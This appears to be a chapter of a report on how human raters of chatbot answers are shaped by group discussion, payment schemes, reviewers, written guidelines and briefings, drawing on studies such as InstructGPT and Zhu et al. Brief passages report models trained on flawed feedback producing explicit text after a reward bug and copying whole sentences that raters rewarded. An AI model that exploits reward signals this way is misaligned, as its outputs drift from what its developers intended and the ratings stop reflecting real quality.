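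The researchers also simulated each method on the same budget. The complete system reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote of independent workers and 64% for a statistical method that gives more weight to workers who seem reliable. After the first three or four independent workers, hiring more hardly helped, because most people were making the same mistake and only an argument could make them notice it.

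These figures probably overstate how much discussion helps. Drapeau and colleagues chose 20 hard sentences, and the correct answer to every one was "yes". A worker who became more willing to say yes would have scored higher without getting better at judging the sentences. The arguments in the first comparison were also not typical, since they came from the most accurate workers in an earlier run.

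In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer because of a bad argument as abandoned a wrong answer because of a good one. The 84% figure depends on a filter that kept only workers whose own justifications scored as complex on a readability formula. A filter like this could be a problem for a company that wants to know what the public prefers, because people who write complex explanations may have different tastes from everyone else.

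In another test, workers changed their answer 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one the researchers had written, but the changes were about equally likely to be corrections either way. Accuracy after reconsidering was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the workers', a difference that could be due to chance. This is relevant to adjudicators because an expert's explanation may persuade many more people without making each change of mind more trustworthy.

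### Talking it through

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) let workers talk in real time. They recruited 316 crowd workers for two tasks. One asked whether a sentence linked a person to a place, the same kind of question MicroTalk used, and the other asked whether an Amazon review was sarcastic.

Each worker first labelled ten texts alone. The software then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Members used pseudonyms such as "Joyful Joliot", and each had to explain their choice in a group chat. An hour later they returned, commented again and privately chose a final label, and they could also mark the case "irresolvable". They saw each other's final choices only afterwards. Some groups lost a member and continued as a pair with opposite views.

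The researchers could measure accuracy on 25 of the person-and-place sentences. Workers were significantly more accurate after discussing a case than in their first answers. They were also more accurate than 26 workers who saw only how others had voted and 24 who reconsidered without any new information. Neither of these smaller groups improved detectably. So on questions with a known answer, hearing the reasons seems to help more than seeing the votes. However, the researchers left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

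Workers were less likely to resolve disputes that they attributed to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. When everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of the odds when nobody did. However, workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and a group that has failed to agree may be quicker to call the question a matter of taste. Pairs with opposite views resolved their disputes more often than groups split two to one.

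Groups that settled a dispute could still agree on the wrong label. They were more likely to agree on the correct one when they attributed the dispute to missing context, and less likely when they thought the case needed someone with more expertise. Both results only just reached statistical significance, but they are plausible. Workers had instructions not to guess at what a sentence left out, and a colleague can remind them of that, but discussion can't supply knowledge that all three people lack.

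More surprisingly, groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount were less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did. The data don't show why, but perhaps in the groups that did better, one member often had a decisive argument and the rest had little to add.

Schaekermann and colleagues argue that their method discouraged groupthink, the tendency to go along with the majority. In groups split two to one, agreement on the majority's label was about as common as all other outcomes combined. But those other outcomes include both unresolved cases and agreement on the lone dissenter's label, so the result would look the same if dissenters almost never persuaded anyone and merely refused to give in half the time.

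The payment may also have encouraged people to give in. Workers earned $6 for completing all stages and expected another 50 cents for each dispute in which the whole group chose the expert's answer. With up to ten disputes, the bonus could reach $5. A worker who held out could therefore cost the other two money.

Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argue in *Revolt* that even simple concepts are hard to define completely in advance, and that honest workers will interpret an incomplete definition differently. Their system uses these disagreements to find ambiguous concepts and groups related items, so that the organiser, rather than the workers, can decide afterwards how to label each group. For example, raters might disagree about whether a chatbot is "helpful" when it refuses to guess a medical dose. The organiser would then see such refusals as a group and make one decision about them. Chang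 and colleagues report good labels without detailed guidelines, but at a higher initial cost.

### Correcting a misreading or removing dissent

The case for discussion is strong when most raters have overlooked the same rule or fact, as seems to have happened on many of MicroTalk's hard sentences. An organiser who forbids all discussion to protect independence may never learn that they missed it.

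The objection is strongest when raters are asked for their own preferences. Suppose 30% of users prefer a warm chatbot answer and 70% prefer a brisk one. If groups of three raters talk until they agree, and the majority always wins, only about 22% of groups will choose the warm answer. A majority vote without discussion would give the same 22%, but the organiser could still recover the 30% from the individual labels.

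Whether a rater should change a label after discussion depends on what the colleague said. If the colleague said, "The second answer gives Sunday's opening hours and the user asked about Monday," the rater can check the claim. "Most people find that tone annoying" is only information about other people's preferences, and it shouldn't change a label that records the rater's own taste. Real conversations mix both kinds of comment, and a rater who accepts the point about opening hours may then feel awkward about defending the tone.

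Schaekermann and colleagues make a similar distinction. For tasks with several valid interpretations, they advise groups to encourage people to defend their views and to change them only for reasons such as a false assumption. An "irresolvable" option helps because it lets the group finish without a false consensus. For preference data, though, discarding the irresolvable items would be a mistake, since they show where users want different things.

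### Paying raters to match

An organiser who can't check every answer may pay raters for matching each other. Suppose a rater prefers chatbot answer A, expects 70% of peers to choose B, and earns 1 for matching a randomly chosen peer. The rater can expect to earn 0.7 on average by reporting B but only 0.3 by reporting A, and so has an incentive to hide their preference.

If everyone who prefers A reasons this way, the dataset will show unanimous support for B, even though 30% of raters prefer A. Ten raters could even all prefer A and all report B because each wrongly believes the others prefer B.

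A rater who expects to lose work after too many mismatches has the same incentive to agree as one who is paid a bonus for agreement. Raters on a project with a fixed agreement threshold, such as the 90% that *Cheems* required, might have it too.

Paying raters for matching answers can work when they can verify the answer. If two people each look up a train time, each can expect an honest and careful colleague to find the same one. Paying for matches fails on questions like MicroTalk's, where most people are wrong, because a rater who knows the right answer loses money by giving it.

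#### Peer prediction

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a remedy called peer prediction, which pays raters according to how well their report predicts a peer's report. It relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so that people who prefer A give a higher estimate of A's popularity than people who prefer B do.

A simple version pays more for a match on a rare answer. Suppose the organiser knows that 20% of people usually choose A and 80% choose B, and pays 1 divided by the matched answer's share. A match on A then pays 5 and a match on B pays 1.25. The rater who prefers A still expects 30% of peers to choose A, while a rater who prefers B expects 17.5% to do so.

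| Report | Pay for a match | Average pay if the rater prefers A | Average pay if the rater prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.30 × 5 = 1.50 | 0.175 × 5 = 0.88 |
| B | 1.25 | 0.70 × 1.25 = 0.88 | 0.825 × 1.25 = 1.03 |

Both raters now earn more by telling the truth, including the one who expects to be in the minority. But the scheme depends on what raters believe about their peers. Someone who prefers A and knows the preference is unusual might expect only 15% of peers to share it. That rater would expect to earn 0.75 for reporting A and 1.06 for reporting B, and so has a reason to lie.

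Raters can also cheat together. If everyone is honest, they earn 1.13 each on average. If they all agree to report B without reading anything, every report matches and they earn 1.25 each. If they all reported A, they would earn 5 each, though an organiser would probably notice.

Preference labels pose a further problem. When software shuffles the order of two chatbot answers, each position wins about half the time across the whole dataset. An organiser who used those shares would pay 2 for a match on either answer, which would bring back the original incentive to follow the majority. The organiser needs to know how popular each particular answer is, which is what the raters are paid to find out.

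#### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't need a known share. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how many others will choose each option. The payment rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be "surprisingly common", meaning more popular than people predicted. The score for an answer is

log (actual share ÷ average predicted share)

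where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of raters choose A but the average prediction was 20%. With natural logarithms, A scores log(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.41. If B gets 70% against a prediction of 80%, it scores −0.13. The minority answer earns more because people underestimated it. A rater can't know the result beforehand, but people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do. They therefore have reason to think that others will underestimate it, and that an honest answer will pay best.

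Prelec's proof assumes a large number of raters who share the same background beliefs and expect others to be honest. With three to five raters per item, one person can change the shares too much for the score to be reliable. Few raters will work through the formula, so most have to trust the organiser's claim that honest answers earn more. Drapeau and colleagues also doubt that the method works well for questions with two options or for problems that need careful reasoning. Even a perfect payment scheme would only make raters honest, so a team whose members had all misread a rule in the same way would still agree on the wrong answer.

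Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen (2011) compared several social and financial incentives in an experiment on online workers who analysed the content of written material. Workers were more accurate when a scheme asked them to think about how their peers would respond and tied money to this. Results varied a lot with the difficulty of the task. The finding suggests that such schemes can increase care, but it doesn't show that they lead people to reveal unpopular tastes, because the experiment measured accuracy, which applies only to questions with correct answers.

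### Reviewers who can remove raters

A reviewer can catch a misread prompt and explain the error before the rater repeats it. If the reviewer can also end the rater's contract, the rater has a reason to enter whatever the reviewer is likely to accept. Chang and colleagues warn that screening workers or looking for poor work doesn't fix ambiguous guidelines, and can lead an organiser to reject honest work. A rater who reads "helpful" in a reasonable but unexpected way might look careless to a reviewer.

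OpenAI has reviewers who check whether contractors have used AI. According to a September 2026 International Business Times summary of an investigation by 404 Media, internal guidelines bar them from using AI detectors because the detectors are unreliable. Reviewers look instead for a pattern of signs such as repetitive phrasing, many em dashes and unusually fast work. They may not use AI themselves, including the writing assistant Grammarly. One document indicates that some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors.

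The rules come from documents that 404 Media reviewed. Mercor, a firm that supplies contractors for this work, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. How often this happens is less certain. Two of three unnamed contractors told 404 Media that people had lost work over AI use, and one said it happened "all the time". That contractor also described shared Slack channels full of "Is this AI?" posts and said the answer was often yes. A former contractor supplied what they described as a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) repeats the 404 Media findings without new evidence, so the coverage rests on one investigation.

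None of these accounts measures an effect on scores. The ban has a good purpose, because raters who consult the same chatbot may all copy its mistakes. But an honest rater who fears a false accusation might slow down, write more awkwardly, or choose the answer whose merits are easier to explain in plain words. Only the last would change a preference label, and no one has reported whether it happens.

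Someone who chooses answers at random, as the contractor mentioned earlier admitted to doing, might also pass the check by writing their own explanations.

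## Written guidance from the employer

Reviewers check raters' work against the employer's guidance, so its wording can influence scores even if raters never speak to a reviewer or to each other. Every rater on a project gets the same guidance, so a single rule can correct hundreds of people at once or give them all the same bias.

### From a rule to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to treat a mild burn. Output A is accurate but brisk, while output B is friendlier but gets a detail wrong. A rater gives A 6 out of 7 for accuracy and 3 for warmth, and gives B 4 for accuracy and 6 for warmth. The output the rater records as better depends on how much weight the employer gives each quality.

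| Weights | Output A | Output B | Better output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.7, warmth 0.3 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 | A |
| Equal | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.0 | B |

Output A wins when accuracy has a weight above 0.6, and output B wins when the weight is lower. Two raters who agree completely about both outputs would record opposite preference labels if one worked with a weight above 0.6 and the other with a weight below it.

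The definition of each criterion can also change the result. If the employer decides that leaving out important information counts against accuracy, and Output A doesn't mention when to see a doctor, the rater may lower A's accuracy from 6 to 5. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A's total falls to 4.4 and B wins. OpenAI's definition of "coverage" in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) required raters to mark a summary down for omitting important information and also for including trivial details. Without that definition, a rater might have assumed that more detail was always better.

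Employers can set priorities without using numbers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to choose the happiest continuation of a book passage, but never one with sexually explicit or offensive content, however happy. Google's manual for people who rate search results has a similar rule, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). Raters first check whether a page has a deceptive or harmful purpose, and if it does, they give it the lowest grade, whatever its other qualities.

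A programming mistake showed how strongly the rule about explicit content had affected the ratings. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the reward, so their model learned to produce the text raters liked least. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

Worked examples show raters how to apply a definition. Ziegler and colleagues gave raters about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labelled, and acknowledged that the written instructions did not completely define the task. Raters can also learn unintended rules from such examples. If the happier continuation was also the longer one in most of the 50, some raters might have started to favour longer continuations.

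The same output can get a different score when an employer revises its guidance. Rijo reports that in March 2024 Google made significant factual inaccuracies a sign of an untrustworthy page. A page with such errors could therefore get a lower score that month without having changed. Google's manual grew from 160 pages in 2015 to 182 in September 2025. Anyone who combines ratings from different editions is combining judgments made under different standards.

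Enforcement affects whether raters follow a rule that slows them down. Google expects its search raters to study the manual and pass a test on it. For the book summaries, OpenAI often had a second rater give detailed feedback on the first rater's work, and let the first rater respond. Letting raters respond gives them a chance to point out that the rule itself is at fault.

Organisers rarely know which rule produced a label, because raters usually don't record the guidelines they relied on. If a rater prefers the friendlier answer about the burn, the organiser can't tell whether the rater missed the factual error, noticed it but gave warmth more weight, or followed an outdated rule. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), which points out this gap, proposes recording the relevant guidelines with each label. This would probably slow raters down, but it would help an organiser decide whether to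 retrain a rater or rewrite a rule.

### Applying a rule or giving one's own view

An employer can ask raters to apply a standard or to give their own opinion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its hate speech policy needs prescriptive guidance, because the labels have to follow the policy. Descriptive guidance is needed by a researcher studying how people's ideas of hate speech differ.

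In one experiment, 60 people were randomly divided into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and answered whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

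| What raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa of 0.20 looks low beside the 73.9% agreement because one label was much more common than the other. The two figures imply that people who answered at random, but used each label as often as the group did, would have agreed about 67% of the time.

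The detailed guidelines made a large difference, but the short definition had no detectable effect. The posts that raters disagreed about also did not differ systematically between the control group and the opinion group, so the control group had probably used their own views. A project that asks raters to judge whether chatbot answers are "harmful", and adds a sentence of explanation, may therefore be collecting raters' personal opinions without its organisers realising.

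The participants rated tweets, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbot answers. The experiment also measured agreement, not whether people applied the guidelines correctly.

Röttger and colleagues also explain why an organiser should choose one approach before collecting ratings. Under prescriptive guidance, a disagreement means that somebody misapplied the rules or that the rules have a gap, and the organiser can fix either. Under descriptive guidance, a disagreement may be a real difference of opinion or a careless click, and the organiser can't tell which from the labels alone. Descriptive projects also need many more people. Röttger and colleagues mention one that collected labels from 641 people but covered only 15 texts, while the NVIDIA dataset had three to five raters per item.

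Even very long guidelines leave some cases to personal judgment. In 2021, a whistleblower shared 300 pages of rules for Facebook's moderators. Röttger and colleagues note that extensive legal definitions of hate speech still leave room for interpretation. They recommend a varied group of raters even for prescriptive work, since people with the same background may interpret unclear cases in the same way.

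Small changes in wording can signal which approach the employer wants. One of Coyne's examples, "Which best fits company policy?", invites a rater to think as the company would. Another asks whether most people would find an output offensive, so the rater has to report on the community's views. Many instructions give no such signal. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that a rater couldn't tell from this whether to use the company's sense of these words, the public's or their own.

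If raters guess differently, the dataset will mix answers to different questions. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters in such projects often disagree. For InstructGPT, though, the researchers' answers in the chat room probably settled some of the ambiguity in favour of the company's view.

### Examples that people copy

Guidance usually includes examples, and people may copy more from them than the employer intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing language models. Crowd workers had written the test questions after reading instructions with an average of about eight examples. The researchers looked for the most common word pattern in each set of examples, such as "How long did", and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions.

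On average, about 73% of the examples shared the main pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions workers wrote. In one dataset about how long events last, all the examples asked "how long", and so did 88% of the collected questions. Workers can also exaggerate a pattern. In another dataset, about a third of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing, but well over half of the workers' questions did.

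Questions about the length of events often include "how long" anyway, so a match with the examples doesn't prove that workers copied. Parmar and colleagues therefore collected questions from ten graduate students under instructions with and without examples. With examples, 68% of the questions about the length of events used the main pattern, compared with 38% without them. For questions about names, the figures were 32% and 8%. The participants also used fewer different patterns when they had examples. This is much better evidence of copying than the counts from the 14 datasets, although the sample is small.

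These people wrote questions rather than scoring model outputs, so the result applies to ratings only by analogy. It seems most likely to carry over to the written reasons many raters must give. If every sample explanation in the guidance begins by praising an answer's structure, raters may start to mention structure, and perhaps to look for it. Scores could be affected more subtly. If an employer illustrates a score of 7 with three chatbot answers that all happen to use bullet points, raters might mark down equally good answers in plain paragraphs. The earlier experiment, in which a reference reply raised scores for chatbot replies, makes this plausible, but it didn't test whether people copy particular features.

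Parmar and colleagues recommend using many varied examples, or showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool. In a rating project, random selection would turn some of the shared bias into random error, because raters would not all see the same examples. But they might learn slightly different standards and agree less, which a client could mistake for poor work.

### How laboratories selected raters, 2019 to 2022

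In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues relied on short instructions and automatic checks. Their raters chose the best of four outputs, and Scale AI managed the work. Scale AI first taught the task to a small group of trusted raters. It then took items on which several of them agreed and hid these in the freelancers' work as test questions. Freelancers who did badly on the test questions lost access to the task.

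This method selects people who agree with the trusted raters, but the trusted raters may not agree with the researchers. To check, two researchers each labelled 100 items per task afterwards. On summaries of Reddit posts, the two researchers chose the same summary 61% of the time, two raters did so 46% of the time, and a researcher and a rater did so 38% of the time. Random choices would have matched 25% of the time. The raters may have shared a standard that the researchers didn't hold, but the gap between 46% and 38% is small enough to be chance. When judging how positive a text was, raters matched a researcher more often (44%) than they matched each other (38%).

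The researchers had another reason to think that raters were using a different standard when they looked at the summaries. A model trained on the ratings copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not mentioned copying. Copied sentences were usually accurate, so raters who followed the rules had good reason to reward them.

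Ziegler and colleagues doubted that the missing rule was the whole explanation, because it didn't account for raters preferring the copied text to summaries by people. They suggested that some raters mainly checked for copying because this was quick. Either way, the hidden test questions didn't catch the problem, and could have done so only if the trusted raters had marked copying down.

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to bring raters' judgments closer to their own. They defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments". They gave new raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room, sent regular feedback and kept measuring how often raters agreed with researchers. They also collected ratings in large batches, whereas Ziegler's team had trained the model continuously as ratings came in and often noticed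 poor work too late.

Raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because raters now chose between two summaries and would have agreed half the time by chance. A simple correction subtracts chance agreement and divides by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

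| Reddit summaries | Raw agreement | Chance | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: researcher and rater | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: two researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researcher and rater | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both studies, which suggests that the items were similarly difficult. The rise from 0.17 to 0.54 therefore probably reflects a real change in how raters judged. These figures don't show how much of the rise came from the instructions, the feedback, the recruitment or the slower pace. Raters appear to agree with the researchers more than the researchers agree with each other, but the difference is within the margin of error.

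Stiennon's team wanted raters to judge summaries as the researchers would, so this was a success, but it would have been a failure if they had wanted to find out which summaries Reddit users prefer.

#### Hiring people who agree

For InstructGPT, OpenAI also used agreement with its researchers to decide whom to hire. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how the researchers chose applicants who did well on a screening test. Applicants ranked outputs that the researchers had also ranked, and according to Coyne the researchers set a flexible cut-off at 75% agreement. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored, and rated their own ability to recognise speech that would be sensitive for different groups.

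A cut-off like this can exclude applicants with a minority taste before they do any paid rating. Suppose the researchers prefer brisk answers to warm ones, and 40% of the test items require a choice between the two. An applicant who shares their taste agrees with them on 90% of all items and passes. An equally careful applicant who prefers warm answers agrees with them on 10% of those items and 90% of the rest, or 58% overall, and fails. The remaining raters will then agree that brisk answers are better, mostly because the test removed applicants who preferred warm ones.

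OpenAI's comparison suggests that screening didn't make its raters unusually alike. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Shared instructions or backgrounds may therefore have contributed more to agreement than the test did. But the comparison covers only people these vendors had already recruited, and doesn't show how often either group would have agreed with ordinary users.

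Ouyang and colleagues also changed the order of priorities during the project, from putting helpfulness to the user first when raters labelled training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a user asked how to pick a lock, a rater following the instructions might have preferred a full explanation when labelling training data and a refusal in the final evaluations. Anyone who compared the two sets of ratings without knowing about the change might think that the raters had become more cautious. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions, and the fact that raters received them as part of a paid job, influenced the preferences they collected.

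#### Looser guidance and narrower rules

In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, whose paper Coyne discusses, chose crowd workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They banned a few whose work was very poor, but did not filter workers by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

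This avoids training raters to copy the researchers' taste, but the researchers still decided which conversations counted as sophisticated. People who have such conversations may want different things from a chatbot than other users do.

Glaese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind divided the question for their chatbot Sparrow into specific rules. Raters judged whether the chatbot had broken a given rule, such as the one against threatening statements or the one against financial advice. Coyne sees this as a request for evidence about facts, since whether a reply contains financial advice has a fairly objective answer. The task is also prescriptive in Röttger's sense, because the researchers chose the rules.

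Narrow questions make disagreements easier to trace. If two raters disagree about whether a reply is "harmful", they may have different values, but if they disagree about whether it gives financial advice, one of them has probably misread the reply or the rule needs a clearer boundary. But narrow questions can miss harm that no rule covers, much as Ziegler's instructions missed copying. Coyne recommends dividing ratings into separate dimensions and deciding what the raters are for in each one.

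### Guidelines in recent projects

OpenAI's Project Lily had detailed rules about style in September 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but may not claim personal experience, for instance by presenting itself as a chef or telling users that it knows how they feel. Raters also check for patronising language, too many emojis and "AI-speak". According to Cox's investigation, OpenAI wants a more restrained and professional tone.

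These rules, like the rule against flattery discussed earlier, suit a company deciding how its own product should talk, but they would distort a survey of users' tastes.

Project Lily's raters also don't grade factual accuracy, apart from flagging obvious mistakes. Tom's Hardware infers that other teams probably grade it. A score of 7 therefore roughly means that an answer addresses the request in the right style, but the answer may still contain an error that only an expert would notice. Dividing the work this way is sensible if OpenAI combines the style scores with accuracy scores from elsewhere. If someone used the style scores to measure overall quality, accuracy would count for almost nothing, and the friendlier but less accurate advice about the burn could get the higher score if its tone met the guidelines.

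Engadget reports that in December 2024 Google stopped letting GlobalLogic's raters skip prompts outside their expertise, such as coding or mathematics, and required them to note on such ratings that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

One contractor objected that skipping tasks had increased accuracy by passing them to someone better. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy because raters were only supposed to judge the parts they understood.

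Google's reply is reasonable if it keeps the partial ratings separate. Someone who knows no medicine can still tell that an answer is badly organised. But suppose a well-written answer recommends a dangerous dose. If a doctor gives it a 1 out of 7 and four other raters, who notice only the clear writing, give it a 6, the average is 5. The notes could prevent this only if Google used them when it combined the scores.

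Engadget's account doesn't include ratings from before and after the change, so it can't show whether scores shifted. Google could check this with the changepoint tests described later, or have experts rate a sample of the answers that raters would previously have skipped.

Google's public manual for search raters now covers some AI-written text. Rijo reports that the September 2025 edition added examples for rating AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries shown with search results. Since January 2025, raters have also been able to give the lowest grade to web pages whose main content comes from automated tools and adds little value. Most of the manual still concerns ordinary search results, which about 16,000 contractors rate.

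### Whose judgment a label records

Employers often write their guidance to satisfy a client, and raters may have little say in it. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied this by observing work for several weeks at two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducting 24 interviews with workers, managers and engineers, including some at other firms. The workers labelled images, so the findings apply to judgments of model outputs only by analogy.

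When the researchers asked what "quality" meant, managers and workers said in different ways that it meant doing what the client expects. Workers took difficult cases to a reviewer, and from there the cases could go to a team leader, then a quality analyst and finally the client. Workers seldom settled questions by discussing them with each other. One reviewer was sure she had interpreted some images correctly, but when the client rejected her interpretation, she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

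In one project, workers in Buenos Aires had to sort vehicles at a petrol station, and the client gave them no categories. They worried about what the client wanted instead of relying on their own judgment, and the quality analyst described trying to put herself in the client's place. So an employer who wants raters' own opinions can't get them just by leaving out the rules, because raters who are used to pleasing a client may respond to a request for their opinion by guessing what the client would like to hear.

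In a project in Sofia, workers labelled the sex, age and ethnicity of people in photographs. The client allowed seven ethnic labels, none of them for people from the Middle East, although the labelling company employed only refugees and migrants from that region. The worker who managed the project called the task easy and said that nobody had asked him a question about it. Miceli and colleagues interpret such silence as a sign that workers had come to see the client's categories as natural. Tight deadlines, limited English and fear of losing work could also explain the silence, and the interviews can't rule them out.

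The researchers chose companies with clear hierarchies and workers from poor or vulnerable groups, partly because they expected conflicts over power to be easier to see there. Their findings are therefore good evidence that a client's authority can override workers' judgment, but weaker evidence of how often it does. A well-paid specialist who rates chatbot answers from home may feel freer to object.

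The obvious defence of written guidance is that the client is paying for consistent rules. Röttger and colleagues make this point about content moderation, where a company needs labels that follow its policy even if workers would have written a different one. Coyne's account of raters as an extension of the designers also supports this view. The workers often preferred clear instructions, which made the job easier and helped them meet deadlines. Miceli and colleagues object to standards that serve only profit, but they accept that standard rules aren't harmful in themselves and don't accuse clients of bad intentions.

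The reply works well for questions like how many emojis ChatGPT should use, where the company is deciding about its own product. It is less convincing for ethnic labels, because the people in the photographs have a stake in the result but are not parties to the contract. It also fails if a company buys labels that follow its own rules and then presents them as the public's preferences. Coyne warns that the company could then appear to share responsibility for harmful outputs with its raters, even though it made the important decisions itself.

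Better records would make such claims easier to check. Miceli and colleagues want a dataset's documentation to state whose product the dataset serves, who chose the categories, who settled disagreements and who decided whether a label was correct. They also want clients to keep the instructions they gave. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let people review and challenge the belief behind the labels, but people can only do this if they have access to the guidelines. Anyone can read and dispute the rules in Google's search manual, while the public knows Project Lily's rules only because someone leaked them.

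## What raters are told about the system and the study

Two raters who follow the same guidance can still score a chatbot answer differently if they have been told different things beforehand. They might learn from a briefing who or what wrote the answer, how good the system is supposed to be, or what the organiser hopes to find.

Suppose a company tells raters, "You will compare our new, more accurate model with last year's version, and we hope to confirm the improvement." A rater who stereotypes new AI models as untrustworthy may mark down anything the new one wrote. A rater who believes the claim about accuracy expects good answers and may judge a vague sentence leniently. Another may see no difference between the answers but choose the new model's to help the company, which clearly wants it to win.

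### Human and AI labels

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgments from crowd workers to test the effect of source labels. Workers compared a human-written text with one from a language model on three tasks: making an encyclopedia introduction more readable, summarising a news article, and arguing for a position on a controversial topic. GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 each wrote counterparts to 200 human texts per task, giving 600 pairs for each task. Three workers judged each pair in each of three conditions: with no source labels, with correct labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated"), and with those labels swapped.

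| Share of judgments that favoured the human text | No source label | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Swapping the labels lowered the human text's share of preferences by 32 to 37 percentage points, although the texts were the same. Zhu and colleagues summarise the effect as a preference of "over 30%" for text with the human label, but that is a relative change. A correct label raised the human text's share by about 15 or 16 points compared with no label.

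A simple model separates the label from the text. If the text's own merits add q points to an even split and the human label adds b, then

share with correct labels = 50 + q + b

share with swapped labels = 50 + q − b

For the summaries, b is about 19 and q is about −8. Workers slightly preferred the AI summaries, but the label had more than twice as much influence as the writing. In the other two tasks, b is 16 or 17 and q is only about −2. The texts being compared were close in quality, and a label would probably matter less if one text were full of mistakes.

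Zhu and colleagues noticed no invented facts when they checked some of the outputs, though a rater might reasonably treat an AI label as a warning about such errors. The source also seems irrelevant to whether a paragraph is easy to read. Zhu and colleagues suspect people are reluctant to give up their creative superiority, but they didn't test this.

The unlabelled condition still involved beliefs about the source, because workers had to guess which text a person had written before choosing the better one. They guessed wrong about half the time for two tasks and 43% of the time for summaries. In a statistical test, the combinations of guess and preference were more uneven than chance would explain, though Zhu and colleagues don't report the direction. Even a wrong guess might therefore influence a preference. The labels also gave workers a strong clue about what the researchers were studying,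 so some of the shift may have come from workers doing what they thought the researchers expected.

The experiment is direct evidence about ratings of model outputs, and it matters most when a company wants to know whether its model writes as well as people do. In many projects both answers come from AI, so neither would be labelled as human. Model names might have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test them.

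### Expecting a good system

Patients often feel better when they expect to. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) looked for a similar effect in people who believed that software was helping them. The participants solved word puzzles and judged their own performance, so the findings apply to ratings of model outputs only by analogy.

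In the first experiment, everyone unscrambled the same 20 words in random order, and nothing adjusted the difficulty. The researchers told one group the truth. They told a second group that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. A third group heard that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through the webcam and choose puzzles to suit their stress level.

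The analysis covered 255 people. Those who believed the puzzles would respond to their mistakes rated their own performance higher than the control group did, both before and after the puzzles. The webcam story didn't reliably raise either rating. Actual performance barely differed, and chance could explain the differences. The control group solved 70.6% of the puzzles, the group given the story about mistakes 71.1%, and the webcam group 67.6%.

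In a task closer to what raters do, participants rated how well the difficulty had adapted, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.54 in the control group, 4.30 in the group with the story about mistakes, and 4.00 in the webcam group. The webcam group also gave higher ratings for how well the puzzles had responded to their stress, although the system had no such feature and they had used it for 20 puzzles.

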